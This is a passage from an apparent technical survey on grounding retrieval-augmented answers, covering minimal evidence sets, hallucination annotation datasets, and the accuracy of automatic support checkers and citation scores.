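| Call | Passages checked | Do they support "in the Old Docks"? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | yes | continue |
| 2 | B, C, D | yes | discard A |
| 3 | C, D | yes | discard B |
| 4 | D | yes | discard C |
| 5 | none | no | keep D |

Trying to remove D first would have led to {B, C} instead, because A, B and C support the claim without D. The order of removal determines which minimal set the method finds, and the method does not favor a smallest one. It needs n + 1 calls for n passages, so 20 passages take 21 calls, while testing every subset would take 1,048,576.

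The method only works if it discards each spare passage before testing the next. If it instead put each sentence of {B, C, D} back after testing it, all three would look unnecessary, because the other two would still support the claim. *CoverSynth* (2026), which describes a way to generate test questions for retrieval systems, measures necessity this way, removing one piece of evidence at a time, and notes that redundant parallel evidence can lower the score.

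Deletion also assumes that support is monotone, meaning that adding passages never destroys it:

if S ⊆ S′ and S supports c, then S′ supports c

A single pass is enough if support is monotone, meaning that removing passages never makes an unsupported claim supported. The method keeps a passage when the others cannot support the claim without it. Later deletions only shrink the set of other passages, so the passage is still necessary at the end.

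Lin and colleagues tested the assumption in a slightly different form. They counted part of a text as sufficient if a model gave an equivalent answer from that part alone as from the full text. For each question they found a minimal set, made 100 larger sets by adding other sentences at random, and asked the model the question again with each one. On average, the model gave the same answer for 88% to 94% of the larger sets, depending on which model was used. To allow for the exceptions, their program, BLIP, repeats the deletion pass until a pass removes nothing, which can take up to n(n + 1)/2 model calls.

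A set of sentences can contain a smaller sufficient set even when no single sentence can be removed from it without losing the right answer. Lin and colleagues imagine a four-sentence text in which only three sets give the right answer, namely the whole text, sentences 1 to 3, and sentence 1 by itself. Deleting one sentence at a time leads to sentences 1 to 3 and stops there, because removing any one of them loses the right answer, although sentence 1 would be enough.

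Deleting one sentence at a time is slow, too. On scientific papers averaging 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question. BLIP first cuts the text into about 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and looks for a short run of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer. Within those blocks, it can delete one sentence, then two, then four, returning to one whenever a deletion fails. Its total cost is comparable to that of answering the question.

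Asking the model which sentences support its answer would take even less computation, but this works poorly. When Lin and colleagues tried it with three models from OpenAI and Google, the listed sentences were enough to reproduce the answer 74% of the time for the best model and 53% for the worst.

### Why a smallest set is hard to find

Li and colleagues were the first to formalize the search for a smallest evidence set in claim checking, and they showed that it is at least as hard as Set Cover, a classic problem. In Set Cover, one is given a list of items and several overlapping groups of them, and must cover every item with as few groups as possible. Here the items are the parts of a claim, and each group contains the parts that one passage supports.

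Suppose a claim has four parts, and five passages support parts {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3}, {2} and {4}, respectively. The last three passages form a minimal set because together they support the whole claim, and removing any one would leave a part unsupported. The first two also support the whole claim, with one passage fewer. Deleting unneeded passages one at a time could end at either set, depending on the order. The smaller set is easy to find among five passages, but finding the smallest set in general is the Set Cover problem, which is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

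The proof idealizes the problem by assuming a perfect model that reports exactly which parts of a claim each passage supports. Real evidence can be harder to handle, because some passages support a claim only in combination. Neither B nor C alone supports any part of "the museum is in the Old Docks", so a list of what each passage supports individually would not show that the two together support the claim.

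### Searching upward from single passages

In the method Li and colleagues propose, a language model first labels each sentence as fully supporting, partially supporting or not supporting the claim. If no single sentence fully supports it, the program combines the partial supporters into pairs, then threes, using another prompt to filter out redundant pairs. It stops at the first size where some set fully supports the claim. On the museum corpus, it would return {D} and never try {B, C}. Without D, it might find nothing, because a strict model would label B as not supporting the claim, and the program would drop B before pairing.

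They tested the method with Google's PaLM 2 on 528 claims from WiCE, a collection based on Wikipedia, and 268 from SciFact. The score was the share of predicted sets that exactly matched a set chosen by an annotator:

| Method | WiCE | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the best set directly | 45.6% | 24.3% |
| Judge sentences singly, then pool the partial supporters | 56.8% | 47.9% |
| Build up combinations and check each one | 64.0% | 59.1% |

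Most of the gain came from judging sentences one at a time, before checking combinations. Li and colleagues warn that the scores measure agreement with annotators more than correctness, since annotators miss valid sets and tend to include extra sentences for context. They also say the worst-case running time is too long for a production system.

An approach that needs less computation is to train a model to estimate how much evidence is enough. *Less is More* (2025) describes a system that ranks the available clues, finds the smallest number of top-ranked clues that leads to a correct answer, and trains a model to predict that cutoff. The result depends on the ranking, because a useless clue near the top stays in the evidence set.

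*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) combines adding evidence with deleting it. Its dataset has 195 short videos, mostly from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, each with a claim written for it and labeled supported, refuted or insufficient. The evidence consists of 5,510 pieces of text: descriptions of video frames, stretches of transcribed speech, and web search results. The program ranks the pieces by relevance, selects up to ten, and adds them one at a time until the model judges the evidence sufficient with at least 80% confidence. If the selected pieces run out first, the verdict is "insufficient". Otherwise, the program tries to delete each piece it added.

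The main score is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the system is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the true cases it finds. With Claude Sonnet 4, the program scored 0.510 using 4.5 pieces of evidence per video. The model scored 0.518 when given nearly all the evidence, 27.7 pieces per video. The difference is not statistically significant, though with only 195 videos the confidence interval runs from 0.08 worse to 0.06 better for the program. Both scores are low. The program got 54.4% of verdicts right, and answering "supported" every time would have got 49.7% right.

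Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, present Certify, a system that starts from the question instead of the passages. A language model breaks the question into single facts and records which of them the answer needs together. For example, answering which of two films came out first requires both release dates. Certify searches for one fact at a time and links each fact to the passages that state it, checking that each passage is about the right person or thing. A mechanical procedure then determines whether the linked facts yield an answer, and a deletion pass removes passages the answer doesn't need. Answers from the resulting minimal sets were 80.0% correct, against 56.7% when the model read everything retrieved. Zhang and Sun prove that the decision to answer is sound, assuming that the search, the breakdown of the question and the links are all correct.

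### What a minimal set is good for

The most obvious benefit is less reading. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who search police files for officers' names, and one of their example files is 35 pages long. At 400 words a page, it has 14,000 words and takes about 58 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Suppose an answer makes six claims, each with a minimal set of two 20-word sentences. The reader then checks 240 words, which takes one minute. If the system can only point to 100-word passages, the reader has to check 1,200 words, which takes five minutes, so the length of the passages matters as well as their number.

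Finding a minimal set also identifies unnecessary citations. If an answer cites A, B and C for the museum's district, A can be deleted because it contains only dates. A padded list can make an answer look better researched than a single good citation would, and researchers measure this padding with citation precision.

When a claim turns out to be wrong, a minimal set narrows the search for the cause. If a system cites {B, C} and the museum is not in the Old Docks, then B is false, C is false, or the step from them to the claim is faulty. In a non-minimal set of 20 citations, the error could be anywhere, and a reader who finds a mistake in one still doesn't know whether the claim depended on it.

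The first step of the deletion method also detects claims with no supporting set. The four sentences together do not support "The museum exhibits ships", and if support is monotone, one failed call on the whole corpus rules out all 16 subsets. For closed-world grounding, this check matters more for catching unsupported claims, whether or not they are true, than for saving time.

### Whether shorter evidence helps people

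The reading-time calculation assumes that people check answers just as well with less text, but few researchers have measured whether they do. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface for checking answers about scholarly papers, notes that there is little research on how experts use such evidence in practice.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three popular articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

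| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation accepted far more answers than the 70% that were right, and they were significantly worse at spotting the wrong ones. People with the three paragraphs accepted slightly too few answers and took 28% less time than people with the full article. That saving is much smaller than in the police-file calculation, partly because the articles were short and readers could answer all five questions from one reading. For answers that drew together a list or a summary, people did somewhat better with the full article than with the paragraphs, though not significantly. The paragraphs came from a word-matching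 search, so the study measured the effect of short evidence in general, not of minimal sets.

Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing minimal sets in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*. Five computer science students checked 100 claims in two ways. In one, they saw a fixed selection of evidence sentences picked by a model. In the other, they revealed ranked sentences one at a time and stopped when they felt sure. With the ranking, they read fewer sentences per claim (2.48 on average, against 3.85) and reached the right verdict more often (94% of the time, against 74%). Most of the difference in accuracy came from claims they could not decide, which made up 23% of the total with the fixed selection and 5% with the ranking.

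The fixed selections were evidently often incomplete, and a true minimal set would presumably have done better. Even with the ranking, people read more than they needed, since the smallest annotated sets averaged 1.88 sentences. The study had only five students, but the finding suggests that a sensible system would show the minimal set first and keep the rest of the evidence easy to reach.

### Contrary evidence outside the set

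A minimal set contains only what supports the claim, so it can hide evidence against it. Leave aside E, the sentence with the conflicting opening date, and add another to the original four:

- F: "In 2019 the museum left Pier 4 for the Custom House, in the Market district."

A reader who sees only D will still accept that the museum is in the Old Docks, and so will a reader who sees only B and C. Both are minimal evidence sets for that claim. But a careful reader of all five sentences would conclude that the museum has moved and that B and D are probably out of date. The claim is not grounded, because the corpus as a whole no longer supports it.

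Here monotonicity fails, because adding F removes support for the claim. The deletion method detects this only if the checker is strict enough to reject the claim on the first call, when it receives all five sentences. A lenient checker may accept the claim because D states it word for word. The method will then discard F as unnecessary, and the reader will never see the sentence that undermines the claim. Methods that build up from single passages are even more likely to miss the problem, because they can stop at D before checking F. Li and colleagues leave contradictions out of their method.

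The remedy is a second search, for passages that would undo the support. After finding a set S, a program can add each of the other passages to S in turn and check whether the combined passages still support the claim. For {D} this takes four calls, and the check fails when F is added. The grounded answer then changes to something like "The museum moved from the Old Docks to the Market district in 2019", for which {C, F} is a minimal set. An interface can also show supporting and contradicting evidence side by side. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a system in which a model labels each passage it extracts as supporting or contradicting a statement.

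Adding one passage at a time to the evidence can miss a contradiction that depends on two passages together. Suppose one document reports that the museum moved to the Custom House and another places the Custom House in the Market district. Neither document by itself rules out that the museum is in the Old Docks. Checking the answer against the whole corpus at once covers this case, but it is harder for the checker.

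Zhang and Sun handle conflict separately from sufficiency. In their scheme, sufficiency is monotone because a passage that states a fact still states it when other passages are added. New passages can still change the decision to answer, because they can introduce a rival value. An optional rule makes Certify abstain if a rival value has at least as many supporting passages as the chosen one. Counting passages is a crude test, because ten old leaflets that place the museum in the Old Docks would outnumber F, even though F is correct.

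### Claims of absence

"The documents contain nothing about the museum's exhibits" is the correct abstention for the original corpus. A reader has to read all four sentences to verify this, because any sentence left unread might mention a ship. The entire corpus is therefore the only supporting set, so it is both minimal and smallest. In the 35-page file, a reader could check each supported claim in ten seconds but would need the full 58 minutes to check an abstention.

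Makers of test data have had to work around this. FEVER's annotators recorded no evidence for claims labeled "not enough info", so to train a system on those claims, Thorne and colleagues had to pair them with stand-in sentences taken from a related page or at random. In MiniVer-V, the annotators did choose evidence for the "insufficient" verdicts, and these sets were the largest, averaging 4.58 pieces compared with 3.25 for supported claims. Chen and colleagues explain that the annotators needed more evidence to show that no compact set was sufficient. But four or five pieces out of 28 cannot show that, and may at best show which evidence came closest to being sufficient.

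A system can instead report what it looked for and failed to find. When Certify abstains, it names the missing fact, such as the release date of the second film. Zhang and Sun tested this by deleting the passages that stated a needed fact and searching the corpus to confirm that nothing else did. Certify named the deleted fact in 87.6% of the cases they could trace. A reader still has to trust the search, but looking for one release date is much easier than confirming that a corpus lacks an answer.

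### When the checker is wrong

The deletion method relies on the checker at every step, and the checker's two kinds of error have different effects. If it wrongly rejects a set, the method keeps a passage it could have dropped. In the museum example, if the checker had rejected {C, D}, the result would have been {B, D}, which is correct but larger than necessary. A wrong acceptance does more harm. Suppose the method has reached {B, C} and the checker accepts C alone because a sentence about Pier 4 and the Old Docks seems similar enough to count as support. The method then permanently discards B, and the reader gets a citation that never mentions the museum.

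Small error rates add up over many calls. If a checker is wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 34% chance (0.95²¹) of making no errors in 21 calls. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is 81%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a checker that misreads a sentence once will tend to misread it again, but having a second checker verify the final set is still worthwhile and takes only k + 1 calls.

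Wrong acceptances were the largest source of error in MiniVer-V. In 36 of the program's 89 wrong verdicts with Claude, it gave a definite verdict when it should have answered "insufficient", after accepting 3.6 pieces of evidence on average. With a weaker checker, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the program ended with a single piece of evidence on 60% of the videos, compared with 17% for Claude, and scored significantly worse than the same model did with all the evidence. A very small evidence set can therefore be a sign that the checker accepts evidence too easily. The method of Li and colleagues depends on recognizing partial support, but on SciFact, PaLM 2 found fewer than one in ten of the partially supporting sets.

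Testing for the same answer, as BLIP does, is riskier than testing for support. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone produces the same answer, so deleting the other numbers can make 3 look like the evidence for the average. A model may also know the answer from training and repeat it no matter what is deleted. Checkers have the same weakness if they judge whether a claim is true instead of whether the passages support it. One test that takes little compute is to give the checker the claim with no passages. It should answer no for any claim that needs the documents. If it answers yes, it is drawing on parametric knowledge, and the sets it finds are worthless as evidence.

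## How well people and automatic checkers judge support

Finding a minimal evidence set requires a good checker. Researchers evaluate a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so errors or disagreements in the labels limit what the comparison can show.

### How far people agree

Rashkin and colleagues, who devised the "According to P" test, also studied whether people without special expertise could apply it. They worked with nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, all native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. Training started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which the annotators had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. The average time to rate a conversational answer fell from 375 seconds in the pilot to 73 seconds by the end, partly through practice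 and partly because the annotators no longer had to write justifications.

The outputs came from two datasets of conversational answers, one of news summaries and one of sentences describing tables. Pairs of annotators agreed on attribution 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for one of the conversational sets. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The verdicts also depended, as they should, on whether the model had seen the document. Annotators found 87% to 88% of its understandable answers attributable when it had, compared with 22% to 25% when it had not.

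The annotators agreed less with experts than with one another. Two of the researchers served as the experts, labeling 50 examples from each of two datasets and settling their differences by discussion. Individual annotators matched the experts' verdicts on attribution 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for conversational answers. Where they differed, the experts were usually stricter. In one example, an answer states that John Mayer created a charitable fund in 2002, and the passage attributes the fund to someone it calls only "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the experts did not, because the passage could in principle be about another Mayer. Annotators can therefore agree closely with one another even when they are all more lenient than the experts.

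Answers written by people often failed the test too. Only 16% of the human-written replies in one conversational dataset passed, and 54% of the news summaries did. One reply correctly dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but the year does not appear in the supplied passage. The people who wrote these texts had other aims, such as being engaging, and nobody had told them to keep to the document. Training a model to imitate these texts will therefore teach it to add unsupported facts.

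### What annotators count as unsupported

The best-known collection of labels for RAG systems comes from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*. They gave six models 2,965 prompts of three kinds, which asked for an answer based on three passages, a description of a business based on structured data, or a summary of a news article. Annotators then marked every unsupported stretch of text (a span) in the 17,790 responses and sorted the spans into four types:

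| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the source | The source puts the best ultrasound pictures at 24 to 30 weeks, and the answer at 20 to 32 | A law against "disparaging" trademarks becomes a law against "disqualified" ones |
| Baseless addition | The data list takeout, and the description adds delivery | A recipe calls for onions, and the answer calls for cooked onions |

Two annotators labeled each response independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% on which spans of text were hallucinated.

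Hallucinations were common even though the question-answering prompt included an instruction to rely strictly on the passages and a sentence to use if the answer was missing. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 29.1% of answers to questions and 68.6% of business descriptions.

In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues followed the closed-world standard by counting a claim as a hallucination if the source did not mention it, even if it might be true. They gave these possibly true spans an extra tag. In the question-answering task, 846 of the 2,927 marked spans (29%) have this tag, so a checker that accepts any true claim could miss more than a quarter of the spans it should find.

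Another tag covers empty fields in the business data. Some models read an empty field as "no", as if a restaurant with no entry for Wi-Fi had no Wi-Fi. This is Reiter's closed-world assumption applied to incomplete data, and the annotators marked it as a hallucination. Such readings account for 209 of the 354 spans they marked in GPT-4's business descriptions.

Researchers often reduce the span labels to a single verdict per response. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked span, and acknowledges that this discards the type and severity of the errors. This fits the rule that every claim needs support, but it gives the cooked onions the same weight as a wrong date for a medical scan. A checker's accuracy on these verdicts therefore does not show how serious its mistakes are.

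Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, concluded that two labels were too few. Their dataset has 660 summaries, written by ten models from 66 passages. The eleven annotators were mostly specialists in hallucination detection, and they could choose from four labels:

- Consistent: the passage supports the summary.
- Benign: the summary clearly adds something, but world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it up, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
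- Questionable: people may reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- Unwanted: the summary contains a clear hallucination that is not benign.

The researchers added the label "benign" because users often value what a model contributes from its own knowledge, and "questionable" because the annotators disagreed about some cases. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.58 when the researchers treated questionable cases as a separate class and grouped benign cases with consistent ones. Agreement was much lower before the annotators discussed their differences, with alpha sometimes as low as 0.

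Model rankings depend on which labels count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49.2% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. If questionable and benign cases also count, its rate rises to 83.6% and it drops to a tie for seventh. The higher figure is closer to what a closed-world standard would give, but it is probably a little too high because some benign additions follow logically from the passage.

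### Absent claims and contradicted claims

Valjakka and colleagues show how much a checker's verdicts depend on whether it is looking for claims that the reference lacks (a test of faithfulness) or claims that the reference contradicts or that are untrue (a test of factual correctness). Their 900 answers came from three small models, which each answered the same 300 questions. One annotator labeled all the answers for factual correctness, and a second labeled 300 of them independently. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as alpha, was 0.81. The first annotator accepted 499 answers and rejected 401. Adding up the published counts for three of the automatic checkers gives:

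| Checker | What it judged | Accepted answers it flagged (of 499) | Rejected answers it missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | faithfulness | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

The flagged answers count as false alarms only by the standard of factual correctness, and many of the 381 that GPT-5.4 flagged were unsupported. The references were short answers, so almost any full reply adds something to them. When the researchers removed the added material and had the answers judged for faithfulness again, the false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

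The difference between the two language models matters more for closed-world grounding. Given the same instruction to judge faithfulness, Claude flagged less than a quarter as many accepted answers as GPT-5.4. It seems to have let many true but unsupported claims pass. Nobody labeled these answers for faithfulness, so the study doesn't show which model followed the instruction better. Anyone using a language model to check grounding should first test it on claims that are true but unsupported.

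### How a checker works through an answer

Suppose a system answers a question about the Harbour Museum with "The Harbour Museum stands on Pier 4. It opened in 1931 and exhibits ships." A typical checking procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. The second sentence contains two, so there are three in all.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "It opened in 1931" becomes "The Harbour Museum opened in 1931."
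3. Select passages for each claim, either the ones the answer cites or the ones a search of the corpus finds.
4. Judge whether the passages support the claim. Sentence B supports the first claim and sentence A the second, but nothing supports the third.
5. Combine the verdicts. Two of the three claims have support, so under the closed-world rule the answer as a whole fails.

Each step can go wrong. A language model usually splits sentences into claims, but a program can also do it from the grammar. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a method that splits a sentence by mapping which words depend on which others. From a sentence about cups of glass and plastic, it extracts "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic", each with its own citations. Mistakes in splitting rarely changed the verdict. After researchers corrected the extracted claims, the verdict stayed the same for 1,930 of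 1,935 claims in one dataset and 3,891 of 3,923 in another.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose meaning, even when the split is done correctly. If a museum opened before it was rebuilt, "The museum was rebuilt and then opened" gives the wrong order of events, but the two claims it splits into are both supported. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues had their annotators judge whole summaries.

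The second step is harder than replacing pronouns. If the program fills in the wrong name, the checker will correctly judge a claim that isn't in the answer. In the third step, selecting too little text can leave out evidence spread over several sentences, like B and C. Selecting too much is also a problem, because long inputs make some checkers less reliable.

A checker's small errors add up when its verdicts on individual claims are combined, as in the deletion method. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, will reject about 40% of fully supported answers with ten claims. Reporting the share of supported claims avoids this problem, but a ten-claim answer with one invented drug dose could then score 90%.

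Splitting summaries into claims helps some checkers but not others. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on four sets of human-labeled summaries, both claim by claim and as a whole. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Splitting raised the average score of one small checker from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of a larger one from 73.5% to 71.2%. GPT-4o also did better on whole summaries, though the researchers used different prompts for the two tasks. Apparently, larger models can follow a whole summary and lose useful context when they see only pieces of it.

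### Entailment models and small trained checkers

The oldest type of checker still in wide use is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). For grounding, the premise is the selected passages and the hypothesis is the claim. A popular NLI model is TRUE, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights that researchers trained further on six datasets of labeled text pairs, including FEVER. It returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

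An NLI model like TRUE gives the same result for absent claims and contradicted claims, which suits closed-world grounding. Its main weakness is that it cannot detect partial support. If a passage supports half of a sentence, TRUE returns 0, just as it would for an unrelated passage.

More specialized checkers learn from examples of supported and unsupported text. Human labels are scarce and expensive, so MiniCheck trained its models on artificial examples of hallucinations produced by GPT-4. The company Vectara developed HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) to rank language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million weights and was trained partly on data from RAGTruth. By 2025, people had downloaded HHEM more than 3.5 million times. Such models are cheap enough to run on every answer a product gives, but they miss many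 of the subtler errors that newer language models make.

A newer approach trains a simple classifier on the internal signals of a small language model as it processes the documents and a finished answer. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) use unmodified Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights as these "readers". The signals include how much attention the reader gives to the documents while it processes the answer. The method works even when the answer came from a commercial model whose internals are secret. On two of three test sets, the detector built on the 4-billion-weight reader beat the best of nine language models, of 4 to 9 billion weights, that were prompted to judge the answers. For every size of reader, the classifier also worked better than prompting the same model to judge the answer. A model's internal signals apparently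 contain information about support that its written verdicts do not reflect.

### Language models as judges

The simplest checker is a language model that is given the documents and the answer and asked whether the documents support the answer. Early checkers of this type raised too many false alarms. When Niu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check RAGTruth responses, it caught 97.9% of those with hallucinations, but only 46.9% of the responses it flagged had one. For answers to questions, two out of three flagged responses had no hallucination. They also trained Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, on RAGTruth's labels. It caught 80.7% of the hallucinated responses, and 76.9% of those it flagged had a hallucination. The comparison favors the trained model because it had learned these annotators' conventions from thousands of examples. Even so, its F1 score was only 52.7% when it had to mark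 the exact hallucinated text.

An imperfect checker can still help choose between answers. Niu and colleagues took responses to 450 prompts from two models that hallucinated often. Picking one of the two responses at random gave a hallucination in 52.4% of cases. Picking a response in which the trained checker detected no hallucination lowered the rate to 19.3%, but for 122 of the prompts neither response met that condition.

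Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, which gives a language model examples to help it judge summaries. The dataset FaithBench has ten human-labeled summaries of each article. To judge one of them, FaithJudge gives the model the article and the other nine summaries, with the hallucinations marked and linked to the relevant parts of the article. These examples show which details of the article models tend to get wrong. With more examples, FaithJudge caught more hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms.

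A poster on the same work by Tamber and colleagues includes a summary of a news report about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The report calls the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary drops "reportedly". The summary also says there were no casualties or leaks, while the report says only that there were "no reports of casualties or toxic leaks". FaithJudge flagged both changes. The poster calls the dropped "reportedly" a factual error because the researchers knew of too little evidence that paraxylene causes cancer. That evidence is irrelevant to grounding, because the report does not assert that paraxylene causes cancer.

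FaithJudge needs other responses to the same source that people have already labeled. It therefore suits a benchmark that reuses the same articles for every new model, but is of little use to a company whose customers ask new questions about new documents.

### Scoring citations

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the judgement of support into two scores for answers with citations. Their benchmark, ALCE, treats each sentence as a single claim and uses TRUE as its checker. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the checker finds that the passages P entail the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence s that cites the set of passages C:

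recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A citation c is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence without it:

φ({c}, s) = 0 and φ(C \ {c}, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences, and its citation precision is the average over its citations. Here are the scores for a three-sentence answer about the museum:

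| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| The museum is in the Old Docks district. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 0, B: 1, C: 1 |
| The museum exhibits ships. | B | 0 | B: 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, because the third sentence has no support. Citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. In the second sentence, A scores 0 because it contains only dates, and B and C support the sentence without it. B and C each score 1 because the sentence loses its support if either is removed. In the third sentence, B scores 0 because a citation cannot be precise if the sentence lacks support. Removing either A from the second sentence or the whole third sentence would raise precision to 75%, but only removing the third sentence would raise recall, to 100%.

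The precision test resembles the test for a minimal evidence set, since both remove one passage at a time. ALCE is more lenient because it never penalizes a citation that supports the sentence by itself. An answer that cites sentence D and a guidebook that also places the museum in the Old Docks gets full marks, though either would be enough. Gao and colleagues intended this because writers often cite additional sources for credibility, and readers may want more than one for something like medical advice.

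The test makes less sense when citations support only part of a sentence. Suppose the sentence "The museum opened in 1931 and stands on Pier 4" cites A, B and a leaflet that also places the museum on Pier 4. Neither B nor the leaflet supports the whole sentence, and the sentence is still supported if either one is removed, so both score 0. But deleting both would leave the Pier 4 claim without evidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly penalizes partial support. They tried prompting ChatGPT to detect it, with poor results.

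*ALiiCE* avoids much of this problem by scoring each claim separately. If the answer cites A after "1931" and cites B and the leaflet after "Pier 4", then B and the leaflet each fully support that claim, and both score 1. But the method needs citations in the middle of sentences, and most of the models tested for the paper rarely put them there.

To test ALCE's scores, Gao and colleagues had people judge three systems' answers to a random sample of questions. The automatic verdict matched the human one 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Most of the precision errors were false alarms caused by partial support, and about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant were in fact relevant.

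People and ALCE's automatic checker agreed much more closely on averages than on individual verdicts. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 74.7% when judged by people and 75.3% when judged by the checker, because errors in one direction largely cancelled errors in the other. A checker can therefore be good enough to compare systems even if it is too unreliable to decide whether a particular sentence is supported.

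The checker's errors no longer cancel out when a system uses the checker to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. Automatic recall rose to 83.9%, but human judges measured it at 79.3%. The answers had improved by only about half as much as the automatic score suggested, because picking the highest score also favors answers that the checker overrates.

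Recall and precision don't measure how good an answer is. Answers that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result scored 98.7% on both, but contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's own answers.

### Accuracy on easy and hard cases

FaithBench became known for how badly checkers did on it. In 2024, the highest balanced accuracy was 57.7%, for GPT-4 Turbo, and the highest macro-F1 was 54.9%, for a version of MiniCheck. The scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues ran five checkers on a large pool of summaries and kept the articles whose summaries caused the most disagreement. These cases are harder to judge than typical summaries.

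Tamber and colleagues tested newer checkers on FaithBench and three other datasets. AggreFact has summaries by older models, RAGTruth's are of news articles, and TofuEval's are of meetings. Unlike the 2024 test, theirs left out FaithBench's benign and questionable summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries, with the same prompt for both language models:

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
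|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million weights) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion weights) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

HHEM and GPT-4o were among the five checkers used to choose FaithBench's articles, which may have lowered their scores there. A differently worded prompt raised o3-mini's score to 68.8% on FaithBench but lowered it to 69.2% on TofuEval.

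With FaithJudge's labeled examples, o3-mini reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench. It missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. Some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors, since Tamber and colleagues noticed some in FaithBench. The examples also helped with question answering, though less, raising balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's answers from 81.6% to 85.4%.

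The 84.0% figure overstates how well FaithJudge checks closed-world grounding because it leaves out the benign cases, most of which involve true but unsupported claims. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84 benign summaries. When Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable summaries as unsupported, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%. The judge may have accepted true additions because they matched what the model had learned in training, or because the human labels in its examples marked such additions as harmless. The judge model, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

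Different judges can also give very different hallucination rates for the same answers. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, using FaithJudge's method. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, o3-mini flagged 52, and Gemini itself flagged 31. Gemini was also the most lenient judge of the other two models' responses, so favoritism toward its own responses does not fully explain its low count. All three judges ranked Llama last and differed only on the order of the other two, so a single judge's ranking is more trustworthy than its hallucination rates.

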